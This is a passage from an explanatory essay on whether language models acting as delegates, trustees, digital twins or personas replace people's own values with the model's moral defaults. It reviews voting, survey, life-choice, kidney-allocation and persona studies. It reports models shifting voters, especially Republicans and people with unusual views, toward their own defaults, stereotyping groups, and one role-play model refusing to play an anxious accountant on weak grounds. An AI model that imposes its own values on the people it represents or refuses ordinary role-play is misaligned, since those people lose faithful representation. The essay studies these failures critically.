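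The other set of prompts asked for just two scores per option, and the researchers combined them with a single weight, here called β:

total = β × (short-term score) + (1 − β) × (long-term score)

This weight can decide the vote, as it does for a voter named Maria, a Republican who manages people at an arts organisation and cares for her elderly parents. As her delegate, a model predicted that she would vote against universal healthcare because she values fiscal conservatism and individual responsibility. As her trustee, it scored a yes vote at 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term, and a no vote at 75 and 50. If β is the weight on the short term, the total for yes is 70 − 15β and the total for no is 50 + 25β, so yes wins whenever the researchers set β below 0.5.

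### How the votes moved

As the researchers gave the long term more weight, trustee votes on contested policies moved toward the model's default. When they weighted the long term heavily, trustee votes matched the default more often than votes in the delegate condition did, by 15 percentage points for Claude Sonnet and 20 for GPT-4o.

One of the clearest shifts is on immigration. On average, the models acting as delegates predicted that 59% of the voters would support an increase, while as trustees they voted for it on behalf of 92%. Support rose from 59% to 77% with Claude Sonnet, from 66% to 98% with GPT-4o, and from 46% to 92% with the smaller Claude Haiku.

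On some policies, predicted support moved away from the model's default. Claude Sonnet's default was against raising the minimum wage, but the support it predicted among voters rose from 64% when it acted as their delegate to 72% when it acted as their trustee. Claude Haiku's default was against letting employers and colleges consider race and gender, but support rose from 43% to 74%. GPT-4o's default was against longer sentences for violent crime, but support rose slightly, from 41% to 46%.

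In all three exceptions, the default was no and the votes moved toward yes. The published results for every wording show that this is a general pattern. Across the four models and twenty contested wordings, the trustee condition raised agreement in all 35 cases where the default was yes, but lowered it in only 19 of the 45 cases where the default was no. The table splits each model's average by whether the default was yes or no, with the delegate figure first and the trustee figure second.

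| Model | All contested wordings | Default was yes | Default was no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% → 72% | 58% → 80% | 57% → 68% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% → 78% | 65% → 97% | 64% → 66% |
| GPT-4o | 63% → 83% | 64% → 95% | 61% → 74% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% → 73% | 62% → 96% | 63% → 43% |

The trustee condition also produced a tendency to vote yes, whatever the proposal. GPT-4o mini voted for a universal state pension on behalf of every voter. When the wording was reversed to say that people should earn their pensions individually, it voted yes on behalf of 81% of the same voters. Perhaps a model that has to describe what a policy would do for someone more readily produces benefits than drawbacks.

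This tendency doesn't explain everything. If it raises agreement with the default where the default is yes about as much as it lowers it where the default is no, averaging the two changes cancels it out. The remaining shift toward the default is about 16 points for each Claude model, 21 for GPT-4o and 7 for GPT-4o mini. The correction is rough, since agreement can't rise above 100%, but it suggests that the default, or something correlated with it, affects the other three models much more than GPT-4o mini. The correction also weakens the finding that larger models show larger shifts, at least for the Claude pair.

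The voters furthest from the defaults moved the most. Agreement on contested policies rose from 19% to 62% for Republicans and from 78% to 81% for independents, and fell from 92% to 86% for Democrats. Republicans were 36 of the 100 voters but account for slightly more than the whole average rise. Agreement rose from 54% to 76% among voters earning less than $50,000 a year, and from 73% to 78% among those earning more than $100,000.

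Shrinkage toward a starting assumption moves the most distant people furthest, which fits the figures for Republicans. But if that assumption were the model's default, Democrats should also have moved closer to it, and they moved away. The results fit better if the target was a common level of 83% agreement. Giving one-third of the weight to each group's delegate figure and two-thirds to that target produces trustee figures of 62% for Republicans, 81% for independents and 86% for Democrats, which match all three results. Two of the three results determine the weight and the target, so only the third is a test, and the match could be luck. But it suggests that the models were moving everyone toward a shared estimate of what is good for an American voter, which usually but not always agreed with their defaults.

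### Better information or imposed values

Fulay and colleagues interpret the shift on contested policies as bias, but they regard a similar shift on policies that experts agree about as a possible benefit. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. Agreement with the expert position rose from 68% to 87% among Republicans and from 79% to 88% among low-income voters.

Some of that may be what an extrapolation should do. If a voter opposes fluoride only because she believes the usual dose is poisonous, she is making the same kind of mistake as Fred when he asks for the wrong box. Learning that the dose isn't poisonous would change her vote without changing her values.

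But the models' defaults matched the expert position on nearly all of these policies, so the votes would have moved the same way whether the models were applying the evidence or repeating their defaults. Telling which they were doing would require policies on which the defaults and the evidence disagree, and the study has almost none. The apparent improvement also depended on the wording. As a trustee, Claude Haiku voted to allow genetically modified food on behalf of every voter, but it also voted for the reversed statement, that food should not contain genetically modified ingredients, on behalf of 86% of them.

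Expert agreement doesn't always settle how a particular person should vote. Economists largely agree that free trade makes a country richer overall. A steelworker can accept that and still want tariffs, because she expects to lose her job or because she thinks her town matters more than cheaper goods. Contested policies involve facts as well as values. Someone's view of the minimum wage may depend on how many jobs they think it would eliminate, so a change in that view could also reflect better information.

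The wording of the trustee prompts is another possible explanation. They define what is good for a voter as overall well-being, and one version lists financial, social, personal and professional benefits. Margaret, another of the fictional voters, is a staunch Republican in poor health who supports her daughter and grandchildren. As her delegate, a model predicted she would vote against universal pensions because she believes in self-reliance. As her trustee, it scored a yes vote 85 and 90 and a no vote 50 and 40, so her vote is yes however the two scores are weighted. Its reasoning covers her health, her expenses and her family's security, but not self-reliance.

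The model may well be right that Margaret would be better off with a pension, but she could know that already and still think it wrong for the state to provide one. A score for personal benefit doesn't obviously account for that belief, so the researchers' definition of her interests can be enough to change her vote, without any new information or any moral opinion about pensions from the model. That definition, which the researchers wrote into the prompt, is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

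Material benefit explains some results better than others. Low-income voters have the most to gain from free healthcare, housing for the homeless and a higher minimum wage, so even an accurate estimate of their finances would have moved their votes toward the defaults. Material benefit is a less natural explanation for the immigration votes. To vote for more immigration on behalf of 98% of the voters, GPT-4o had to score it as good for almost everyone, including most of the 36 Republicans, though the researchers had found no settled expert view on the subject. A general default in favor of immigration could easily produce those scores. The default vote was also about society, while the trustee vote was about a single person, so when the two match for nearly everyone, it is reasonable to suspect that one influenced the other. The tendency to vote yes explains little here, because GPT-4o voted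 against limiting or reducing immigration on behalf of 93% of the voters.

The long-term weighting fits this suspicion too. A biography contains some evidence about what a policy would do for Carlos in the next five years and very little about years 25 to 30. The further ahead the model forecasts, the more it has to rely on general assumptions about the policy. But some policies bring their benefits late, as cutting emissions is supposed to, so sound forecasting could produce the same pattern.

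The starting point is also uncertain, because the delegate votes are predictions about people who don't exist. Nobody can check whether a real Republican with Margaret's biography would vote against the pension. Peng and colleagues found that digital twins exaggerate how closely some opinions follow ideology. If the delegates did the same, real Republicans would agree with the defaults more often than 19% of the time, and part of the rise to 62% would only correct that exaggeration.

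Fulay and colleagues did not ask real voters whether they would accept the trustee's choice after hearing the reasons. They list this among the studies they would like to see, along with a test of whether people endorse trustee-style reasoning once they know its drawbacks. There seems to be no published replication yet, with either real people or current models. The four models in the study are several generations old. Newer models might follow a biography more closely, or they might favor their own views more strongly if the trend toward firmer moral judgments continues.

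## Why different people receive similar answers

Fulay and colleagues invented their voters, so nobody could check the models' answers against those of real people. Digital twins make that check possible because each one simulates a real person who can answer the same questions. The largest such comparison so far is by Peng and colleagues, who first released it as *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*.

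### Twins of real people

The researchers recruited Americans who had already answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning, economic preferences and shopping. They put each person's answers, about 128,000 characters, into a prompt and told a model to answer new questions as that person, creating a "digital twin." The people and their twins then took part in the same 19 preregistered studies. The studies covered subjects such as privacy, political donations, luxury goods and hiring by algorithm, and produced 164 outcomes to compare. The main results come from GPT-4.1.

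The first measure was accuracy, which is 1 minus the average gap between twin and person, as a share of the scale. For example, if a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the gap is one-sixth of the scale and the accuracy is 0.833. The researchers varied how much the model knew about each person:

| What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full record of more than 500 answers | 0.748 |
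| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 |
| (Random answers, for comparison) | 0.629 |

The difference between the full record and the demographic facts was too small to distinguish from chance. Compared with no information, the full record reduced the average gap from 0.266 to 0.252 of the scale, or by about 5%. There was some room for improvement, since people who answered the same questions twice matched their earlier answers with an accuracy of 0.817.

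On average, the full-record twins' answers were also closer to the uninformed model's (0.175 of the scale away) than to those of the people they represented (0.252 away). This is weaker evidence of substitution than it seems, for reasons that depend on how much a good set of predictions should vary.

The uninformed model's answers are an imperfect measure of its moral defaults. Its prompt had an empty profile but still included the instruction to answer as a person, with human biases and limitations, so the answers may mix the model's own views with its guess about people in general.

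### What accuracy misses

A model can score well on accuracy by giving answers near the middle of the scale. Suppose people's answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a model answers 0.5 for everyone. The average gap between its answers and theirs is 0.25, so its accuracy is 0.75, about the same as the full-record twins', although it uses no information about any individual. Real answers are rarely spread so evenly, but a high accuracy score can still come mostly from information about where people's answers tend to fall.

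For each question, the researchers calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's answers, which shows whether the twins who gave higher answers represented people who gave higher answers. A model that gives everyone the same answer can't do well on this measure, however sensible that answer is. The average correlation was 0.197, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. It was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes, so the twins captured some real differences between people, but only weakly.

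Correlation and accuracy can diverge sharply. One of the studies asked people how much they felt a lack of control. Using the full record instead of demographic facts alone raised the correlation between twins and people from 0.105 to 0.555, but raised accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907. The record greatly improved the model's ability to tell people apart, even though accuracy barely changed.

Some researchers report a different correlation, which compares one person's answers with their twin's across many questions. This correlation is usually higher, because nearly everyone gives high answers to some questions and low answers to others, and a twin with no individual traits can follow the same pattern. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) reports consistently higher correlations within a person than across people. Only the correlation across people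 helps show whether differences between the answers Ana and Ben get reflect real differences between them.

The correlation of 0.197 may reflect the limits of the records rather than how well the model used them. Peng and colleagues also trained a conventional statistical model on the same records, together with other participants' real answers to each new question. Its correlation stayed below 0.29 even when it was trained on 650 people. The twins, which were given nobody's answers to the new questions, did about as well as that model did when trained on 180 people. More than 500 answers apparently don't determine most of what people would say about these subjects, or at least neither method could predict it from them.

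Records can be much more informative when the new questions are similar to the old ones. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins of 500 participants in a long-running German household survey and tested them on 183 questions withheld from the records. The best correlation was 0.590 and the best accuracy was 78.8%. Accuracy was about four points higher than in the American study, while the correlation was three times as high. Such surveys ask about work, family and household equipment, so one answer often limits what another can be. A record of someone's views on promises is unlikely to limit their answer to a new moral question as much.

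The form of the record also affected accuracy. When the German twins had all the available information, they were more accurate with a person's original answers than with a narrative summary. In the American study, a summary one-tenth as long as the full record did about as well, but it consisted mainly of scores and short statements. A narrative gives its writer more room to interpret the person.

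### Newer models

Peng and colleagues repeated their comparison with GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 they trained further on the participants' earlier answers. None did significantly better than the original GPT-4.1. Centaur, a model trained on ten million choices people made in psychology experiments, did worse than GPT-4.1.

No one seems to have published a rerun of the 19 studies using the leading models of late 2026. Zhang and Ma came closest. They used the same participants' records but tested the twins on 17 older tasks, mostly classic experiments on judgment. Their models included DeepSeek V4-Flash, Gemma 4 and gpt-oss-120b. Accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, and two older DeepSeek models scored highest. Most correlations across people were below 0.30, and on about half the tasks they were no higher than chance could produce.

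Sixteen of the experiments had found an effect in the human participants, such as a tendency to judge an argument more favorably when it supports one's own side. DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of these effects, while the other models reproduced between five and seven. So a newer model can become better at imitating how people in general behave without becoming much better at telling one person from another.

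### One choice for everyone

A generic answer can be surprisingly hard to improve on. For *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026), about 2,900 Americans read pairs of short life stories and chose the life they would prefer for themselves. The researchers varied details such as income, age at death and hardship at work. An example in the paper, which the experiment did not use, follows Mia, a folk musician who tours with her brothers, collects cowboy boots and never marries.

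The researchers gave the same pairs to GPT-5.4, telling it only that it was an adult American. Its choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. Two people who saw the same pair chose the same life 61% of the time, while GPT-5.4 chose the same life as a given person 66% of the time when it answered immediately and 68% when it reasoned first.

This doesn't mean that the model understands people better than they understand one another, because the participants were choosing for themselves, not predicting anyone else's choice. When they saw the same pair again about four weeks later, they made the same choice only 74% of the time, whereas GPT-5.4 repeated its choice more than 90% of the time. Another person's choice therefore reflects that person's tastes and a good deal of chance, while the model's choice reflects little of either.

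Abdel Haq and colleagues separated these influences with a simple statistical model, which assumes that people sometimes choose according to a settled preference and otherwise choose at random. On that assumption, people choose at random about 30% of the time, and settled preferences split 80% to 20% on the average pair. They estimated that GPT-5.4 identifies the majority's preference in 86% of pairs when it answers immediately and 92% when it reasons first, though both figures are uncertain by more than ten percentage points.

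The same estimates imply that a model that always picked the majority's preferred life would match people's choices 71% of the time. A model that knew each person's settled preference would match them 85% of the time, missing the rest because some choices are random. GPT-5.4 was already close to 71% without any information about the people. To get closer to 85%, it would have to recognise which people really would prefer a life that most others would turn down.

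The researchers then gave GPT-5.4 each person's age, gender, marital status and number of children. In another version, they added the person's answers to eight questions about attitudes, including how much they valued a long life and financial comfort. Agreement with the person stayed between 66% and 68% in every version, even though the model was using the information. With the attitudes in the prompt, it departed from its generic choice in about 18% of cases when it answered immediately, compared with 8% when the researchers asked the original question again. Since agreement barely changed, about as many of the additional changes must have moved away from the person's choice as toward it.

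A model can vary its answers according to people's records without bringing the answers noticeably closer to what those people would say, so different answers don't rule out substitution. But the eight attitudes may have been poor evidence about these choices, so the result doesn't show that a fuller record would fail in the same way.

It's also unclear whether GPT-5.4's generic choice was its own preference or an estimate of what Americans want. It was told to be an American and asked what it preferred, so its answer could be either. When it reasoned first, it placed more than twice as much value on a long life, relative to income, as the participants did. When it answered immediately, its valuation was statistically indistinguishable from theirs. Reasoning still slightly improved its predictions of individual choices.

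### How much the answers should vary

The twins in the American study gave less varied answers than people did. Their standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread around their average, was lower for 154 of the 164 outcomes. Even the best possible predictions vary less than the people they describe, so the narrower spread alone doesn't prove that the model was replacing people's views with its own.

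Suppose that many people have exactly the same record as Ana. They would still disagree about some questions that the record leaves open. The best single prediction for all of them, in the sense of the smallest average squared error, is their average answer. The *law of total variance* then divides the variation among people into two parts:

variance of people's answers = variance of the best predictions + average variance among people with the same record

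The last term is zero only if the records fully determine each person's answer. Otherwise, the predictions must vary less than people's actual answers. If the records contain nothing relevant, the best prediction is the same for everyone.

The amount by which they should vary less follows from the correlation. Let Y be a person's answer and P the best prediction from their record. The error, Y − P, is unrelated to P, because any remaining relationship could be used to improve the prediction. The covariance of Y and P, which measures how much they vary together, is therefore just the variance of P. Writing SD for standard deviation:

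correlation = covariance of Y and P / (SD of Y × SD of P) = (SD of P)² / (SD of Y × SD of P) = SD of P / SD of Y

The spread of an ideal predictor's answers, divided by the spread of people's answers, equals the correlation between the two. The twins' correlation was about 0.20, so if they had been ideal predictors, their answers would have had about one-fifth of the spread of people's answers.

The distances that Peng and colleagues measured suggest that the twins varied considerably more than that. People's answers were on average 0.266 of the scale away from the uninformed model's answers, while the full-record twins' answers were 0.175 away, or about two-thirds as far. This is only a rough substitute for the ratio of standard deviations, because the twins' distance also includes random differences between runs of the model and any shift that having a profile caused in all the twins' answers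 alike. But it would have to overstate the twins' spread more than threefold for them to be ideal predictors.

The twins' answers varied less than those of the people they represented, but probably still more than the twins' ability to predict those people's answers justified. If two-thirds is about right, when one twin's answer was one point higher than another's, the corresponding people differed by only about 0.3 points on average.

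Some of the excess was random. Language models normally choose their words partly by chance, and the twins performed better when the researchers minimized this randomness. Some of it came from stereotyping, which exaggerates the differences between groups, as in the twins' views on price regulation.

For the same reason, the twins' closeness to the uninformed model doesn't prove substitution. If the uninformed model had given the population average, an ideal predictor with a correlation of 0.20 would have been about five times closer to that average than to the people it predicted. The twins were only about one and a half times closer to the uninformed model than to the people they represented.

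Making the answers more varied does not solve the problem by itself. Zhang and Ma adjusted twins' answers to a personality questionnaire to match the distribution of people's answers, and the correlations across people consistently fell. Such an adjustment can make a group of twins look as diverse as a real population while assigning the unusual answers to the wrong people.

Questions with fixed options can remove even more variation. In one scenario that Zhang and Ma used, about 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine, but only 0.2% of Gemma 4's twins and 5.3% of gpt-oss-120b's refused it. The models may be applying their own default view of vaccines, but they could also produce this result by choosing the most likely answer for each person. If the records gave no hint of who would refuse, that answer would always be to accept, since 55% of people do. Choosing it for everyone would be right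 more often than picking 45% of the twins at random to refuse. Asking for a probability instead of a choice would show whether the model's estimate of the refusal rate was accurate.

### Telling an average from a default

The generic answer a model started from can't be identified from the spread of its estimates or their correlation with people's real views. In the earlier calculation for Ana and Ben, people's real views had a standard deviation of 1, and each record contained four pieces of evidence. If the model starts from the population average of 5, its estimates have a standard deviation of 0.71 and a correlation of 0.71 with people's real views, as the law of total variance requires. If it starts from its own default of 7 instead, every estimate rises by 1 because the model is now pulling everyone toward its own opinion, but the spread and correlation stay the same.

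Only the average changes, so the useful comparison is between averages. In the American study, the twins' average answer differed from people's by 0.352 standard deviations on a typical outcome, and the difference was statistically significant for 125 of the 164 outcomes. Adding the full record did not bring the averages closer. For a pollster this error is modest, about what one would expect from surveying only eight to ten people, but adding more twins doesn't reduce it because they all share it.

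Many of the errors also followed recognisable patterns. The twins were more likely than their human counterparts to believe that people are fair and can be trusted. They were more willing to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare, more accepting of algorithms in hiring and less bothered by targeted advertising. They also knew more than their counterparts. In one task Zhang and Ma used, participants estimate how many countries Africa has after seeing an arbitrary number, which usually sways people's guesses. Gemma 4's twins gave the correct figure, 54, more than 99% of the time.

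The African example is close to pure substitution, though of a fact rather than a value. Few people know the figure, so 54 is a poor prediction of almost anyone's answer, and the model evidently supplied it from its own knowledge. The errors about attitudes are harder to interpret. Peng and colleagues think the underlying model is the likely source, but they leave this for later research to test. That would require asking the model for its own answer to each question, as Fulay and colleagues did with policies, because inaccurate information about what Americans think could produce the same errors.

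An average can also hide errors in opposite directions. If a model pulls Ana up by 2.5 points and someone on the other side of its default down by 2.5, their average is still correct. Comparing each person's error with their distance from the model's default is more informative about individuals. People with unusual moral views are furthest from the default, so the model can move them the most.

### The "Artificial Hivemind"

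Models tend to produce the same few ideas whenever a question has many good answers, which might be another, simpler cause of similar extrapolations. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot and gave 100 of them to more than 70 models, 50 times each. When 25 of these models wrote a metaphor about time, the responses seemed to fall into two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

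The researchers converted each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then scored the similarity of each pair. A score of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction, and unrelated texts score about 0. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's responses to a request was above 0.8. Between different models, the average was 0.71 to 0.82. Two models in the same family wrote an identical motto for a self-help page. If this similarity reflects a real shortage of ideas, asking several companies' models what Ana would think on reflection would provide less independent evidence than it appears to.

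These scores looked high because responses to unrelated requests scored only between 0.1 and 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (September 2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues objected that this baseline was far too low, because two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary even if they express different ideas. Using responses the original team had shared, they compared pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Even these pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72.

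Some of the original effect remained. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61% of pairs did, even under a setting meant to increase variety. A river also appeared in 80.5% of the responses that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from 15 newer models and in 90.2% of the original responses they examined. The weaver appeared in only 3.3% of those original responses. Their correction therefore weakens the evidence from similarity scores but makes the metaphors look more concentrated than the original description of two groups suggested.

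Neither team knows whether people's answers would vary more than the models' answers. People have long compared time to a river, and a crowd of human writers might do it nearly as often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human responses for comparison but did not use them because they suspected that most came from language models. Jiang and colleagues state in the current version of their paper that the unrelated responses are only a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

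A similarity score for whole texts is a poor test of whether a model has substituted its own moral defaults for people's reflective values. A model might write that Ana would keep a promise to the dead and that Ben would break one. Because the two texts discuss the same question in the same careful tone, they could easily score 0.7 for similarity despite reaching opposite conclusions. Two texts that reach the same conclusion might score lower if one discusses a grave and the other a watch. It is better to compare the conclusions and the reasons for them.

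Making a model's answers more varied does not make them more personal. Schaeffer and colleagues found that when a model was told to write as a poet known for unexpected imagery, its most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses they could classify, though the number of distinct ideas did not clearly increase. A similar instruction might lead a model to give Ana and Ben different answers, but it would add no evidence about either of them.

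## Which commitments disappear

A model shifts unusual moral views the furthest toward its own defaults, but it drops some of them more easily than others. Suppose Ana's record also shows that she refuses to take interest on money. She keeps her savings in an account that pays none, and for thirty years she has run a small fund that lends to neighbours free of charge. The fund can't help everyone who applies, so someone asks a model whether Ana, on reflection, would want the fund to charge 2% interest and make more loans.

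### Minority and idiosyncratic commitments

Suppose Ana belongs to a small church that teaches its members to refuse interest. Her refusal is then a **minority commitment**, one that is rare in the population but common in some group. A model with information about the church's teaching could predict her view from her membership, even if her record didn't mention the fund.

The guess risks stereotyping. If 70% of members follow the teaching, a model that assigns it to all of them is wrong about the other 30%. Models tend to err in this direction. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) found that they consistently overestimate how many members of a subgroup hold its most common opinion. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), models wrote much less varied self-descriptions when playing nonbinary people than when playing men.

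Now suppose Ana's church has no view on interest, and she refuses it because a lender took her grandmother's house. Her refusal is an **idiosyncratic commitment**, part of a combination of views and experiences that can't be predicted from any group she belongs to. If a memory summary reduces the fund and the savings account to "active in her community", the model can't infer the commitment from the rest of the record.

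People can differ in stable ways that the known facts about them don't predict. In a nonmoral visual task in *Telling Is Not Seeing* (2026), some people chose a well-split line in 23% of trials and others chose it in all of them. Each person was fairly consistent, but the facts in the personas given to the models did not predict who chose it more often. The models' choices varied 8 to 20 times less across personas than people's did, and one model chose the well-split line every time. A uniform answer may have been the models' best guess, since they had no useful information about who would choose differently, but it still removed the differences between people.

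Research on whose views models lose has mostly compared groups. The trustee votes moved most for Republican and low-income voters, digital twins were less accurate for people who were not political moderates, and models that infer people's values have underestimated tradition. These comparisons can reveal the loss of a minority commitment, but they would miss the loss of Ana's idiosyncratic one because it would not make the average of any group she belongs to look wrong.

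### Learning one person's choices about kidneys

Testing whether a model can learn an individual's moral views requires many decisions from each of many people. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) used an existing dataset in which 132 people each made 40 choices between two randomly generated patients who needed the only available kidney. The patients differed in age, number of dependents and how much they drank before their diagnosis.

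The researchers showed a language model 20 of one person's choices and asked it to predict the other 20 as if it were that person. For comparison, they fitted two simple statistical models, a decision tree and a small neural network, to the same 20 choices, separately for each person. They also ran the test on a version of the data in which people could flip a coin instead of choosing a patient. The table shows the percentage of choices predicted correctly, first without and then with the 20 examples.

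| Predictor | Two options | With a coin flip allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.5 → 64.2 | 47.2 → 54.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64.2 → 64.1 | 51.6 → 54.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 59.9 → 61.0 | 46.6 → 47.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.2 → 58.0 | 44.5 → 47.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 56.3 → 57.5 | 45.9 → 48.7 |
| GPT-4o | 60.5 → 57.2 | 47.5 → 44.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 59.9 → 54.4 | 48.2 → 43.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53.5 → 51.0 | 40.6 → 42.8 |
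| Decision tree, fitted per person | 76.6 | 71.1 |
| Neural network, fitted per person | 82.4 | 76.1 |

With two options, the examples helped four language models and hurt four, and their average accuracy stayed at about 58%, compared with 50% for guessing. The simple models did far better with the same examples, so twenty choices evidently contain enough information to predict most of a person's other choices, but the language models did not extract it.

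Most of what the language models missed was probably common to nearly everyone rather than particular to each person. In a separate experiment, Dickerson and colleagues fitted the same two kinds of simple model to pooled choices, 30 from each of the 132 people, using only the descriptions of the patients and no information about who was choosing. These models predicted about 77% of the remaining choices, 12 percentage points more than the best language model did when given twenty of the person's own decisions.

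The difference in accuracy between the pooled and per-person models gives only a rough idea of how much people differed, because the two experiments tested different numbers of choices. With two options, fitting each person separately raised the neural network's accuracy by about 6 points and slightly lowered the decision tree's. When people could also flip a coin, it raised the neural network's accuracy by about 10 points and the decision tree's by about 7. So people may differ more in when they refuse to choose between patients than in which patient they choose.

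Refusing to choose can be a moral commitment, for example if someone thinks nobody should rank lives by drinking habits. The researchers also trained four language models on the pooled choices. After training, one matched the simple pooled models, and all four began to flip coins. But more than 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped. The training data did not identify who had made each choice, so the models could learn that people sometimes refuse but not which people do.

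The test suited the simple models, because three numbers describe each patient. It also gave the language models an unusually good record: twenty answers to the same kind of question they had to predict. Ana's record contains nothing so direct about the 2% charge. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most recent models tested and gained the most from the examples, so current models may do better.

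### How far a persona moves a moral rating

Many experiments replace the record with a persona, a short description of someone for the model to play. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, had 15 models play 100 personas and answer 30 questions about moral concerns such as harm and loyalty on a scale from 0 to 5. The standard deviation of the ratings across personas, averaged over the questions, ranged from about 0.66 to 1.04 points, depending on the model. When a model answered the same question repeatedly as the same persona, its ratings typically varied by 0.3 points or less, so chance explains little of the spread.

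A persona can therefore move a moral rating noticeably. The study included no human answers, so it can't show whether the ratings moved in the right direction or by the right amount. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared small open models before and after further training and checked their answers against surveys. The trained versions responded more strongly to personas, but their answers could match those of real people less well. Adjusting the overall strength of the response removed most of this disadvantage, though the models still put some groups in the wrong order.

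A default can also persist when a model is given a persona. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) gave four models 500 personas that combined age, gender, country, social class, ideology and personality. The models judged 131 disputes from the Reddit forum described earlier, chosen because people had split evenly over who was to blame. Ideology and personality affected the ratings most. But in three of the four models, every group of personas on average blamed the poster more than the other people involved. GPT-4o did the same without a persona. The persona changed how much blame the poster received, and individual personas may have sided with the poster.

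*The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the same 131 disputes with 1,144 personas, each defined by 26 traits. Political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variation in any model's ratings. This seems to contradict *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), which found severe stereotyping by ideology. In that study, political views explained about 10% of the variation in real people's attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% in the models' answers.

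The questions probably explain much of the difference. Gender roles are a familiar political topic, while a quarrel between relatives usually isn't. Xiao and colleagues also told the models to judge as impartial observers, which may have weakened the effect of the persona, and ideology was only one of 26 traits. If the type of question matters this much, the same model could stereotype Ana on a political question and use its own default when asked about her loan fund.

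### Views that rarely go together

An idiosyncratic commitment often appears as a view that doesn't fit the person's other traits. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) called a persona *incongruous* if one of its traits makes another less likely, as with a political liberal who supports more military spending. Each such combination may be rare, but in the survey data they analysed, 44.5% of Americans who called themselves liberal or conservative held at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side.

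In one study, seven models were asked to write statements that a persona would agree with, and GPT-4 judged which side of the issue each statement supported. For political personas, 92.5% of statements supported the assigned view when it was typical of the group, compared with 75.9% when it was not. The difference was about 8 points for personas defined by race and 5 for those defined by gender.

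The prompt stated the persona's view outright, but the models sometimes replaced it with one they associated with the group. Their own default views don't seem to have been the cause. When the researchers asked the models the survey questions without a persona, the answer a model favoured was also the one it was easier to steer toward only 51.5% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

Those models are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with the leading models of late 2026. In the closest recent work, *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement*, Chu, Pong and colleagues (2026) gave three small open models backstories based on survey respondents and asked them to predict the respondents' answers in seven subject areas. Average accuracy was 27% to 29%. On politics, all three scored exactly 13.8%, as they would have if they had given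 everyone the same generic answers.

A training method designed to preserve atypical views raised the averages to between 38% and 41%, although one model became slightly less accurate on religion. The averages mix typical and atypical respondents, so they don't show how many atypical views the method preserved. Chu and colleagues warn that the method may fail for people whose views conflict with one another.

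Models can also drop traits because a persona has many of them. When Xiao and colleagues asked models to introduce themselves as their 26-trait personas, the introductions mentioned gender 89% of the time and country 86%, but age only 30% and social class 23%. The count relied on keywords, so it could miss indirect hints. One role-playing model refused to play an anxious, disagreeable accountant, partly because such a person might not have "a stable accounting career". It also objected that the accountant had no education, which is a better reason, since anxious and disagreeable accountants do exist.

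Even if a model keeps a person's unusual view, it may change their related views. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reviews several studies in which simulated people were too consistent, including one in which simulated philosophers' answers to different questions were too strongly correlated. A model with this tendency might keep Ana's refusal of interest but add a general hostility to banks and markets that she has never expressed.

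Some evidence suggests that models make fewer unsupported claims when a user's details are unusual. Sun and colleagues found that 44.8% of claims lacked adequate support when users fitted stereotypes, compared with 37.0% when users defied them, and the share was lower for all twelve models. Stereotyped claims fell from 12.7% to 7.6%, while inventions fell only from 32.1% to 29.4%. But a model that makes fewer unsupported claims about Ana could still leave out the loan fund.

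### When a commitment looks like an error

A model can also drop a commitment that it has interpreted correctly, because an unusual view can look like an error that reflection would correct. It might write that Ana would come to see her refusal of interest as a reaction to her grandmother's loss, and would accept a small charge that let the fund help more families. The answer uses her record and sounds like moral progress, so a reader could easily miss that the model has replaced her commitment with its own default.

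Yudkowsky's concept of muddle makes this kind of answer easy to justify. If Ana wants to help her neighbours but refuses a charge that would help more of them, a model can call this a contradiction that reflection would resolve. The model that refused to play the accountant made a similar judgment about which traits belong together. No published experiment seems to have measured how often models remove unusual commitments when they idealise a person, so it is plausible but untested that commitments disappear this way.

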